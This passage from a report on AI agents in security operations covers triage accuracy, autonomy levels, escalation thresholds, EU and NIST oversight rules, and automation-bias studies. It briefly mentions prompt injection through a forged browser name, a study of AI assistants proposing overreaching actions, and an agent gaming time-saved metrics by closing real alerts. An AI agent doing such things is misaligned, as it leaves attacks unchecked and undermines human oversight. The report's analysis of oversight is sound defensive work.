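About two-thirds had therefore been misled at least once. The survey didn't count how often the teams had asked, so it's hard to say whether this is a lot. Ten bad answers out of twenty would be alarming, but a rate of ten in fifty thousand might be lower than a human colleague's. The rise from 45% to 63% may come from heavier use, so it doesn't prove that the tools got worse. The share of respondents using AI in their security strategy grew from 50% to 78% in the same year, and people who use a tool more see more of its faults.

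The share of respondents who had confidence in AI to make decisions without human involvement was highest for classifying threats, at 49%. It was 40% for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, 37% for alert triage, 30% for confirming that a threat is real and 29% for spotting unusual behaviour. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley concludes that AI tools are good at structured problems and weak at new ones that depend on context.

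That may well be right, but few teams have the data to check it. Only 25% of respondents said they track what share of real threats their AI catches, while 45% said they track the time and money it saves. An agent could score very well on time and money saved by closing every alert, including alerts about real threats.

The survey's backers have mixed interests. SANS benefits if readers conclude that their staff need training, and the 14 sponsors include Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell AI tools or security products. Bromiley works for the security company Prophet Security. But most of the sponsors would not have wanted a finding that AI often misleads teams.

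### AI-assisted teams in a hacking contest

Most of this evidence concerns AI on its own or people's opinions of it. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025, compared teams of people supervising AI agents with human-only teams. Both groups had the same 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

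Overall, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of other teams. The advantage was smaller among stronger teams, falling to 2.84 times in the top 25%, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. It was largest on challenges of medium difficulty and smaller on the hardest ones. AI-assisted teams all failed to solve the same three challenges. The best AI-assisted team solved 32 challenges, while the best human team solved all 36.

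The 3.2 figure is higher than a simpler calculation would give because Hack The Box calculated the ratio of the two solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average about 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about a third more challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the report gives solve rates of 27% for AI-assisted teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

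Teams also weren't assigned to work with or without AI, and those that set up an agent may be more experienced or more determined than those that didn't. More than half of the human teams solved nothing. If Hack The Box ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI-assisted teams consists of six teams. Accounts of speed also differ. Among all teams that solved a challenge, the report calls AI-assisted teams 43% faster based on median times, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower on average. Both describe the best AI-assisted teams as several times faster than the best human teams.

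Hack The Box sells training for people and AI agents, and in the report it recommends that employers invest in both. It also warns that beginners who use AI solve more challenges without learning to check the answers. This is plausible, but the contest counted solved challenges and didn't test whether anyone could check an answer. The company was more cautious about a later contest, in 2026, where 17 of the top 25 teams included agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that Hack The Box doesn't claim the agents caused those teams' success.

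The narrowing gap suggests that strong practitioners still added something AI lacked in November 2025, but AI can improve a lot in a year. The models that failed the three unsolved challenges were older than Mythos Preview, and the Astra models may be able to solve them. Contest challenges also resemble cyber ranges more than triage, since a correct answer earns points immediately and a wrong one carries little penalty.

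### How far a team can depend on AI, task by task

The ratings below are a judgement based on this evidence. "Dependable" means that current leading models succeed nearly every time under the stated conditions. "With checks" means that AI makes mistakes often enough to matter, but a person or another program can catch them with reasonable effort. The last column lists the main obstacle, since the remedy depends on it. An organisation may only need to wait for a better model, but it has to supply local knowledge itself, and engineers have to change how an agent searches and reviews.

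| Task | Rating | Evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving well-defined hacking exercises | Dependable | Nearly 100% success on the longest tasks in AISI's set, with a fixed token limit (May 2026), as Help Net Security reports | The model, if a team uses a weaker one |
| Taking over a small test network that nobody defends | Dependable | 23 of 23 completed runs by the two Astra models, none by GPT-5.6 Sol (December 2026), according to Mathur | The model; no test yet against active defenders |
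| Summarising threat reports and drafting incident reports | With checks | Favourable opinions in interviews by Thurner and colleagues (to April 2026), but no measured error rate | The model, which can invent details |
| Writing detection rules | With checks | Mixed experiences in the same interviews; engineers can try a rule on old logs | Missing local knowledge |
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | With checks | Many fixed functions wrongly flagged in the tests by Liu and Gao (October 2026); a working attack can confirm a finding | The model |
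| Gathering evidence on an alert and recommending a decision | With checks | AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts in one recording and 1 of 20 in another, in the study by Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) | How the agent is built, and the model |
| Closing alerts without human review | Not dependable | Five standard designs with GPT-4.1 missed 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alerts (October 2026); AIDA has had no test in a working SOC | How the agent is built |
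| Declaring code safe because another tool says so | Not dependable | False assurances cut detection by up to 19 percentage points (October 2026) | How the agent is built: nothing checks the tool's claim separately |
| Deciding whether unusual activity is normal for the organisation | Not dependable | The flagged backups; only 29% of respondents trusted AI alone to spot unusual behaviour, as Bromiley reports (July 2026) | Missing local knowledge |

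## How decisions are divided between AI and people in security operations

An AI agent that makes too many mistakes to close alerts alone can still be useful if people keep the most important decisions. Someone has to choose which decisions those are, and the choice can differ for each action the agent can take. The same agent might search logs freely, end a suspicious login session while an analyst watches, and wait for permission before disconnecting a server.

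### Four arrangements

Suppose someone logs in to the account of the fictional shop's accountant at 02:10, from a country where she has never worked. Two minutes later, a new rule appears in the account that forwards every email about invoices to an outside address. A thief may have her password, or she may be travelling and have set up the forwarding herself to keep up with work. The shop's triage agent finishes its investigation at 02:13 and concludes that theft is likely. The night analyst is busy until 02:35.

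| Arrangement | What the AI may do | What happens to the account | If the analyst never responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Present evidence and recommend an action, which a person decides on and carries out | The analyst reads the recommendation at 02:35, checks the logs and locks the account at 02:45 | The account stays open |
| Human in the loop | Prepare an action that runs only after a person approves it | The analyst approves the lock at 02:37 | The account stays open |
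| Human on the loop | Act by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The agent locks the account at 02:13; the analyst sees this at 02:35 and can unlock it | The account stays locked |
| Action with later review | Act by itself; a person checks the records afterwards | The agent locks the account at 02:13; an analyst goes through the night's locks at 09:00 | The account stays locked until the accountant complains |

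If a thief has the password, the first two arrangements leave him in the account for about half an hour, and the other two for three minutes. If the accountant is travelling, the first two give the analyst a chance to learn this before locking her out. With a human on the loop, she loses access for at least 22 minutes, and with later review, possibly almost seven hours.

The last column is the quickest way to tell the arrangements apart in a real product. A tool that asks for approval but goes ahead after ten minutes of silence does not have a human in the loop. If the analyst looks at the agent's actions only twice a night, the arrangement is later review, even if the policy says a human is on the loop.

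### Proposed levels of autonomy

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose five levels of autonomy, modelled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars:

- Level 0: analysts read the logs and carry out every response themselves.
- Level 1: the AI ranks alerts and recommends actions. Locking an account needs an analyst's explicit approval.
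- Level 2: the AI starts routine responses but waits for confirmation before it does anything critical, such as isolating an important server or a privileged account.
- Level 3: the AI handles defined tasks alone, such as removing phishing mails or isolating infected machines, and calls an analyst when it is uncertain.
- Level 4: the AI runs most of the SOC's work, including recovery after an attack, while people audit it and set policy.

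The labels for these levels are confusing. The framework labels Level 2 "human on the loop", although the AI waits for approval at that level, and Level 3 "human in the loop", although the analyst only supervises. Staff who are told that an agent runs "at Level 2" may understand different things by it. Writing down what the AI and the analyst each do for every action avoids this.

Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

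A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. If both weights are 0.5, the stolen account has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8, and the analysts' trust is 0.7, then A = 1 − (0.2 + 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.82. This falls between Level 3 (roughly 0.7 to 0.8) and Level 4 (roughly 0.9 to 1.0).

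A more serious problem is that the formula gives an agent full autonomy whenever trust is 1, however risky the task, because the last bracket is then zero. An agent that analysts trusted completely would get full authority to shut down the payment system. If both weights, complexity and risk are all 1 and trust is 0, autonomy is −1, which has no meaning. Trust is also an unreliable input, because analysts' confidence in an agent can grow over a quiet month in which its miss rate hasn't changed. The formula is a useful reminder that complexity and risk should reduce autonomy and a good record should increase it, but it isn't suitable for setting permissions. The whole framework is a proposal, which Mohsin and colleagues illustrate with an LLM assistant in a simulated SOC.

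In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues list 29 functions of a SOC and sort them by how much thought, attention and coordination each one demands. Carrying out a countermeasure demands little of any of these once it has been chosen, so it is the easiest part of a response to automate. Choosing the countermeasure demands slow thinking and usually several people. For example, an agent can lock a shop accountant's account faster than any person, but it is harder to decide whether to lock it on the day she has to file the shop's tax return.

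One classification divides AI agents in security operations into four kinds. An assistant only recommends, an auto-pilot runs scripted actions, a companion reasons through a problem with the analyst, and an operator decides and acts within the limited authority delegated to it. One incident may involve several kinds, because autonomy can change between phases of a task.

Yaich and colleagues also add overseeing the agents to their list as a thirtieth function. For tier 1 this can mean approving the actions an agent proposes, for tier 2 adjusting the response with the agent, and for tier 3 designing the system of agents and its limits. They have not yet tested the framework in a working SOC, but listing oversight as a separate function is sensible because it takes staff time, and a manager who doesn't list it won't assign anyone to it.

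### Limiting authority by reversibility and reach

A simpler way to set an agent's permissions is to base them on how hard each action is to undo and how many people or systems it affects. The second level of the framework already does this in part by singling out critical servers and privileged accounts. The table applies this rule to the shop, and the entries in its last column are judgements.

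| Action | How to undo it | Who feels it | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Later review |
| End the accountant's sessions and require a code from her phone | She enters the code | One person, for a minute | Later review |
| Lock her account | An analyst unlocks it | One person, perhaps for hours | Human on the loop |
| Lock the account that runs the payment system | An analyst unlocks it, but the failed payments stay failed | Every customer | Human in the loop |
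| Wipe a server | Staff restore a backup, but may have lost evidence | Anyone who depends on the server | Human in the loop, with a second approver |

Asking for a code, as in the second row, stops a thief who has only the password and delays a travelling accountant by a minute. Such a step often removes the need to choose between locking the account and waiting for the analyst, so designers of these permissions should look for mild actions that gain time before debating drastic ones.

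Small actions can also add up. Locking one account stops one person from working, but an agent that locks fifty in an hour can stop a whole office. So the limits need to cap the number of actions as well as list the permitted ones. Ordinary software outside the model should enforce both, as David C advised for LLMs in general. If the agent's account has no right to lock administrators, a prompt injection can't cause the agent to lock them.

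Closing an alert doesn't fit neatly into the table. It is technically the easiest action to reverse, since an analyst can reopen the alert with one click, but someone has to notice the mistake first. An accountant who is wrongly locked out will call the help desk, but nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, and the attacker's reach keeps growing in the meantime. If an organisation requires approval for every lock but lets the agent close alerts freely, it is using approval to prevent the mistakes it would have heard about anyway.

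### Acting before anyone approves

The argument for automatic action is speed. In November 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported a warning by NIST workshop participants that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. Megas and colleagues likewise list speed and scale among the features that distinguish AI-enabled attacks. Attacks were often too fast for human responders even before attackers used AI. The attacker in the Illinois break-in began downloading files after two minutes, so a half-hour wait for approval would have been far too long. Yaich and colleagues point out that many organisations already automate some responses, using intrusion prevention systems that cut off an infected machine under fixed conditions.

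One argument for requiring human approval is that most suspicious activity is harmless, so most automatic locks would shut out innocent people. A colleague may know that the accountant is on holiday, for example, while the agent may have no way of finding out. Attackers can also exploit automatic responses. If repeated failed logins lock an account, a stranger can lock out the whole staff by typing wrong passwords, without breaking into anything.

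A small calculation shows when each argument wins. Let p be the probability that the account really is stolen, D the extra damage a thief would do while the request waits for approval, and W the cost of locking out a legitimate user. Acting at once is cheaper when

p × D > (1 − p) × W

Suppose p is 10%, D is $5,000 and a wrong lock costs the shop $200 of the accountant's time. Waiting then costs $500 on average and locking costs $180, so the agent should lock the account. If the account runs the payment system and a wrong lock costs $20,000, locking costs $18,000 on average, and the agent should wait. An automatic lock would then save money on average only if p were above 80%.

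This assumes that the lock stops the thief and that the approver would decide correctly. The second assumption favours approval, because reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. The two sides seem to disagree less than they appear to, since the case for speed is strongest for narrow actions that are easy to undo and the case for approval is strongest for wide ones. The workshop's warning is expert opinion and doesn't measure how much damage faster locks would prevent.

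### When an agent should escalate an alert

A similar calculation tells an agent whether to close an alert or pass it to a person. Let p now be the probability that the alert belongs to a real attack. Closing the alert costs nothing if it is harmless and C(miss) if it is real, so on average it costs p × C(miss). Escalating costs C(review), the price of an analyst's time, in both cases. The agent should therefore escalate when

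p × C(miss) > C(review)

or, after dividing both sides by C(miss), when p is greater than C(review) / C(miss). If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $500,000, the threshold is 50 / 500,000, or 0.01%. An agent that is 99.9% sure an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because the remaining 0.1% is ten times the threshold.

The rule assumes that analysts catch every attack they review. If they catch only a share r, the threshold becomes C(review) / (r × C(miss)). When r is one half, the threshold doubles to 0.02%. Poor reviewing therefore means fewer alerts are worth escalating, because each review provides less protection.

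*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives almost the same rule. It counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless, so the threshold is C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)). With the figures above, this differs from 0.01% only in the fourth significant digit. In the paper's example, a missed attack costs only ten times as much as a false alarm, which raises the threshold to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The threshold therefore depends far more on the estimated costs than on which formula is used. A manager is better placed than an engineer to estimate what a missed attack would cost the organisation, so the threshold shouldn't be left to whoever configures the tool.

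The probabilities also have to be calibrated. Of the alerts that the agent gives a 1% chance of being real, about one in a hundred should be real. Statistical methods can correct a model's scores using old alerts with known outcomes, and Chowdhury and Tanvir do this before applying their threshold. Calibration becomes very difficult at low probabilities. Even 100,000 alerts with a true probability of 0.01% would contain only about ten attacks, barely enough to check the figure. An LLM's stated confidence is no substitute for calibration, as the AIDA Strategist's confident mistake about the mail logins showed.

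Chowdhury and Tanvir compared three rules for escalating alerts in a simulation with recorded network traffic and two simple detection models. The first escalated alerts that scored at least 50%. The second required 70% on uncorrected scores, to imitate an analyst who relies too much on the displayed confidence. The third, their own approach, used calibrated scores and the 9.1% threshold, and it reduced the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude.

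The simulation illustrates well why a default escalation threshold of 50% is dangerous, but no analysts took part, so it is not evidence about how people respond to what a screen shows them. The outcome was also largely built in, since a rule that demands more certainty before escalating will miss more attacks. The framework includes a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%. At the error costs used in the simulation, this rule never changes anything, because those alerts are already far above the 9.1% threshold for escalation.

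### How many analysts the reviews need

A SOC that can't trust the probability on a single alert can still apply the rule to a whole day's alerts by using error rates from tests. Suppose it receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks. Suppose also that its agent has roughly the error rates AIDA had in the main ALERT-BENCH test, where it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated about 1.1% of harmless ones.

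| | Alerts per day | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | about 110 | about 9,880 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 120 | about 9,880 |

At 20 minutes each, 120 reviews a day take 40 hours, which would fill the eight-hour shifts of five analysts. Over a seven-day week, that is 280 hours, or seven full-time jobs before allowing for holidays, illness or training. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts without the agent would take more than 3,300 hours a day. The agent saves most of that time, but a SOC with only two people still could not complete the remaining reviews.

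Real attacks take up little more than three of the 40 hours of work, and false alarms take up the rest. Each additional percentage point in the false escalation rate adds 100 alerts and 33 hours. An analyst sees about eleven harmless alerts for every real one, which makes approval fatigue more likely. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person has to approve many actions.

The agent closes about one real attack alert every three days. That is an average of 0.3 among the 9,880 alerts it closes each day, or about 0.003%. This share is below the escalation rule's threshold of 0.01%, so at these costs it isn't worth having people review every alert the agent closes. The share reaches 0.01% when the agent misses about one attack alert in ten. If it misses more than that, it shouldn't close alerts without review.

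All five standard designs in ALERT-BENCH had miss rates far above that limit. AIDA's was below it in both recordings, but the first recording was easy to game and the second had too few attack alerts to be conclusive. The evidence therefore can't show that even the best of these agents is good enough. The limit is also only as accurate as the cost estimates. One attack usually sets off several alerts, so missing one of them may cost much less than $500,000, in which case the SOC could tolerate a higher miss rate.

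Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts doesn't help much here. If analysts rechecked 100 a day, they would spend another 33 hours a day and find a missed attack about once every ten months. They would do better to recheck the closed alerts where a missed attack could do the most harm, such as those about administrators' accounts or the payment system.

### What the EU's rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements for human oversight, but they apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of trouble, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system.

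Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Authority matters in a SOC. At 02:35 the shop's night analyst may understand that the agent is locking the wrong accounts, but if she has to wake her manager before she may switch it off, she lacks the authority the article requires.

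These duties probably don't apply to most security tools. The Act lists safety components of critical digital infrastructure as high-risk uses, but under Recital 55, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A triage agent that only sorts alerts would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk category.

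A security team may still have to deal with the articles in two ways. First, the list also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could qualify as high-risk, especially if the employer uses the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Second, the systems that a SOC protects may themselves be high-risk. An insurer that prices life or health insurance with an AI model needs competent overseers for the model, and its security staff need to know who the overseers are, because an attack on the model may first show up as strange decisions.

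Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### What NIST's draft recommends

The US counterpart, the draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues, adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and is voluntary for most organisations. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026), a summary for the law firm Goodwin Procter, highlights the profile's recommendation that the relevant teams understand which business results depend on AI, can assess the AI's decisions, and can respond when it makes errors. This is close to the EU's demand for competence. Betancourt adds that customers,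 investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow such guidance as more secure, which gives companies a reason to follow it even when it is voluntary.

In their draft, Megas and colleagues take a favourable view of automation. They list automatic lock-downs among the opportunities for AI in defence, and mention teams experimenting with several agents that respond to attacks while checking one another. They leave it to each organisation to keep evaluating whether such tools are mature enough for its needs, and to work out which actions require approval.

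Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft during the year. In April, officials at NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) were still discussing whether to keep, change or drop the priority levels that rank the draft's recommendations. NIST's page for the project, now named *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows the Trump administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence". Employers can draw ideas from the draft, but it would be premature to write its priorities into a contract or a job description.

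The draft's most useful recommendation for dividing decisions is to give AI systems, including the agents that defend a network, their own traceable identities and credentials. If the shop's agent uses the night analyst's login to lock the account at 02:13, the lock will be recorded under her name, and nobody can later tell her decisions from the agent's. With separate identities, an investigator can see which of the two acted, and the shop can withdraw the agent's access without locking out the analyst.

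NIST is also working on guidance that relates more directly to oversight. According to MeriTalk, it plans to update its main incident response guide to cover AI and to write separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. Workshop participants asked for clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners. A SOC needs this clarity when the agent, its model and the monitoring service come from three companies.

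MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that another draft, from August 2026, says qualified staff should always review AI-generated content before an organisation bases decisions on it. That guide covers security programme assessments, which produce a few documents a year. Staff could not review every one of 10,000 alerts a day, so triage needs a threshold for human review.

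### Practice, and who answers for mistakes

Analysts who choose for themselves how to use an LLM seem to keep it in an advisory role. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to an LLM over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other technical records or to improve their writing, in exchanges of one to three turns, and made the high-stakes judgements themselves.

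This agrees with the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, whose participants mostly rejected LLMs for core decisions. The queries are stronger evidence in one respect, because they record what analysts did and not only what they said they would do. But the chat assistant couldn't take actions such as locking accounts, so the queries don't show how much the same analysts would delegate to an agent with tools, or how closely they would watch it.

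People who keep control of a decision also remain accountable for it. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 50% of respondents said that a human decision-maker is held accountable for mistakes. This shows who respondents expect to be held responsible, but not whether that person could have prevented the mistake.

In the staffing example, if the SOC assigns two analysts instead of five to its 120 daily escalations, each review gets 8 minutes instead of 20. If an analyst wrongly closes one, the records will show that the analyst made the decision. But the manager's staffing decision left nobody enough time to check properly. Holding only the analyst responsible would not fix the short staffing that led to the error.

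Who should answer for an error depends on whether a person made the individual decision. When the AI advises or waits for approval, the analyst answers for the decision, provided the SOC gave them the time, the evidence and the right to say no. When the agent acts first, nobody made the individual decision, so the responsible person is whoever gave the agent permission for that kind of action and set its limits, usually the SOC manager or the CISO. It makes sense to write that person's name next to each action in the table of permissions, because a manager who has to sign for automatic locks on the payment system will probably ask how often the agent is wrong.

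## Why human reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps

An AI agent that has to ask for approval is safer only if people refuse its bad requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how often they do. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated AI assistant that proposed 18 actions during a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

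Participants gave permission in one of three ways. Some approved or denied each action themselves. For others, an AI model let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

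| | Approval of every action | AI model screens first | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching requests approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| Overreach blocked, with or without a request | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreach. They might well be stricter about real harm, since no real money or data was at stake. The rate also includes phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Thirty of the 34 approved that call, and without it the rate drops to 32%. Each request described the action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient, and didn't recommend approval, yet people still approved about a third of the more questionable actions. They spent about eight seconds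 on each decision.

After statistical adjustment, rules written in advance blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan's data can't show why they approved more than the others did. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered. None of the day's tasks needed private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have interfered with them, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one.

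Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, the gap was 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The smaller gap between written rules and AI screening was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so a manager can't judge whether oversight works by asking the people doing it how much control they have.

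### Automation bias

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias leads to: commission errors, where someone adopts wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. An analyst makes a commission error by locking an innocent colleague's account on an AI agent's advice, and an omission error by overlooking an intruder because the agent raised no alarm.

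Controlled studies of security analysts are rare. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed one with 40 participants but left it for future work because they lacked the resources and ethics approval. The most informative study comes from Microsoft, which was testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 analysts from outside the company each judge 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick the reader). Bono randomly split the analysts into three groups. In the first, 52 analysts worked without AI. In the second, 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's triage agent and a short justification. In the third, 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that AI was involved.

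The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono falsified some of its verdicts. Every queue contained one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The table shows how often analysts judged each kind of email correctly.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Falsified to "not malicious" | 54% | 83% |
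| Harmless | Correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Falsified to "malicious" | 46% | 52% |

Correct verdicts helped analysts clear harmless mail. But a false "not malicious" verdict raised the share of malicious emails they missed from 17% to 46%, while a false "malicious" verdict made no significant difference. Similarly, the LLMs that Liu and Gao tested on source code disputed most false alarms but few false assurances.

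This was partly a sensible response to incentives. Bono told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. They scored one point for clearing a harmless email and four for catching a malicious one, and their pay also depended on speed. Someone who accepted every "not malicious" verdict without reading the email would have averaged 0.95 points per email, compared with 0.2 for flagging all of those emails as malicious. A SOC that judges its analysts by how many alerts they close creates a similar incentive, although a missed attack may cost it thousands of times as much as a false alarm.

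The order of the emails may have contributed too. Analysts who saw the verdicts got the suspicious emails first, so the mislabelled one came in a run of 20 supposedly harmless emails. Analysts without AI got theirs in random order. The 29-point gap may therefore reflect both the wrong verdict and the tedium of reading that long run.

Experiments in medicine also show that wrong AI advice can mislead specialists. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they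 believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience reduced reliance on the AI in both studies but did not eliminate it. Confidence was a less reliable sign of independent judgment, because pathologists who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that automation bias increases as advice gets harder to check. This matters for triage, where checking a single alert can mean searching several systems.

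### Whether training is enough

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

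Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is an average that includes the three cases where both groups received correct advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

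So 20 hours of training doesn't make people immune to bad AI advice. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. The comparison group also got correct advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

These results apply only partly to a SOC. Doctors and analysts both use expert judgement on incomplete evidence, often in a hurry, and Bono's experiment suggests that analysts also give in to wrong advice. But the size of the effect may differ. The doctors who got flawed advice got it in half of their cases, far more often than a usable triage agent should be wrong. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so analysts with a more accurate agent might be less careful. Unlike doctors, analysts also face attackers who can choose the cases in which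 the agent is wrong, as with the forged browser name that contains an instruction to close the alert.

Analysts can also err by distrusting a good tool. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had participants, not all of them professional analysts, triage simulated alerts with an AI's help. Some participants accepted its recommendations faster and faster. Others, who had seen a misleading recommendation early on, kept checking and overriding the AI even after it improved. The second pattern is hard to interpret because Malamas and Koutras also write that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour, which would mean that everyone saw the same early mistakes.

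### Fatigue, rarity and time pressure

The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, probably too few to tire anyone. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee thought approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

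They also cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. The high rate is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most requests from a coding agent may well be harmless. Until a request arrives that should be refused, which may take weeks, a careful reviewer and a tired one can have the same approval rate.

People also pay less attention when there is rarely anything to find. In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock hypothesised that people recognise malicious emails less reliably when such emails are rare, which they called the "prevalence paradox". A blog post by Kaspersky, which sells security software, explains that the better the filters are, the more likely a message that gets past them is to fool the reader too. Sawyer and Hancock also considered whether an attacker could create this effect on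 purpose, and so attack the operator instead of the software.

A triage agent changes how often the people who review its work see real attacks. In the staffing example, about one in twelve escalated alerts is real, so reviewers have something to find every day. Someone who spot-checks closed alerts could work for months without finding anything, and by then may have stopped checking carefully. Experiments seldom make attacks that rare, and in Bono's queues one email in five was malicious.

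Time pressure had a mixed effect on the pathologists, who judged half of the images under a time limit. The limit did not make wrong AI advice overturn correct judgements more often. But the pathologists relied more on the AI when time was short, and when it misled them, their estimates were further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree, and that some found people rely less on automation when time is critical.

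An analyst must either close or escalate an alert, so the decision can't be slightly wrong in the way a pathologist's estimate of a percentage can. Heavier reliance on the agent might therefore lead analysts to wrongly close more alerts, though these studies didn't measure that. The possibility is still a reason not to halve the time for each review on the assumption that only speed will change.

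### Requests that don't show what an action will do

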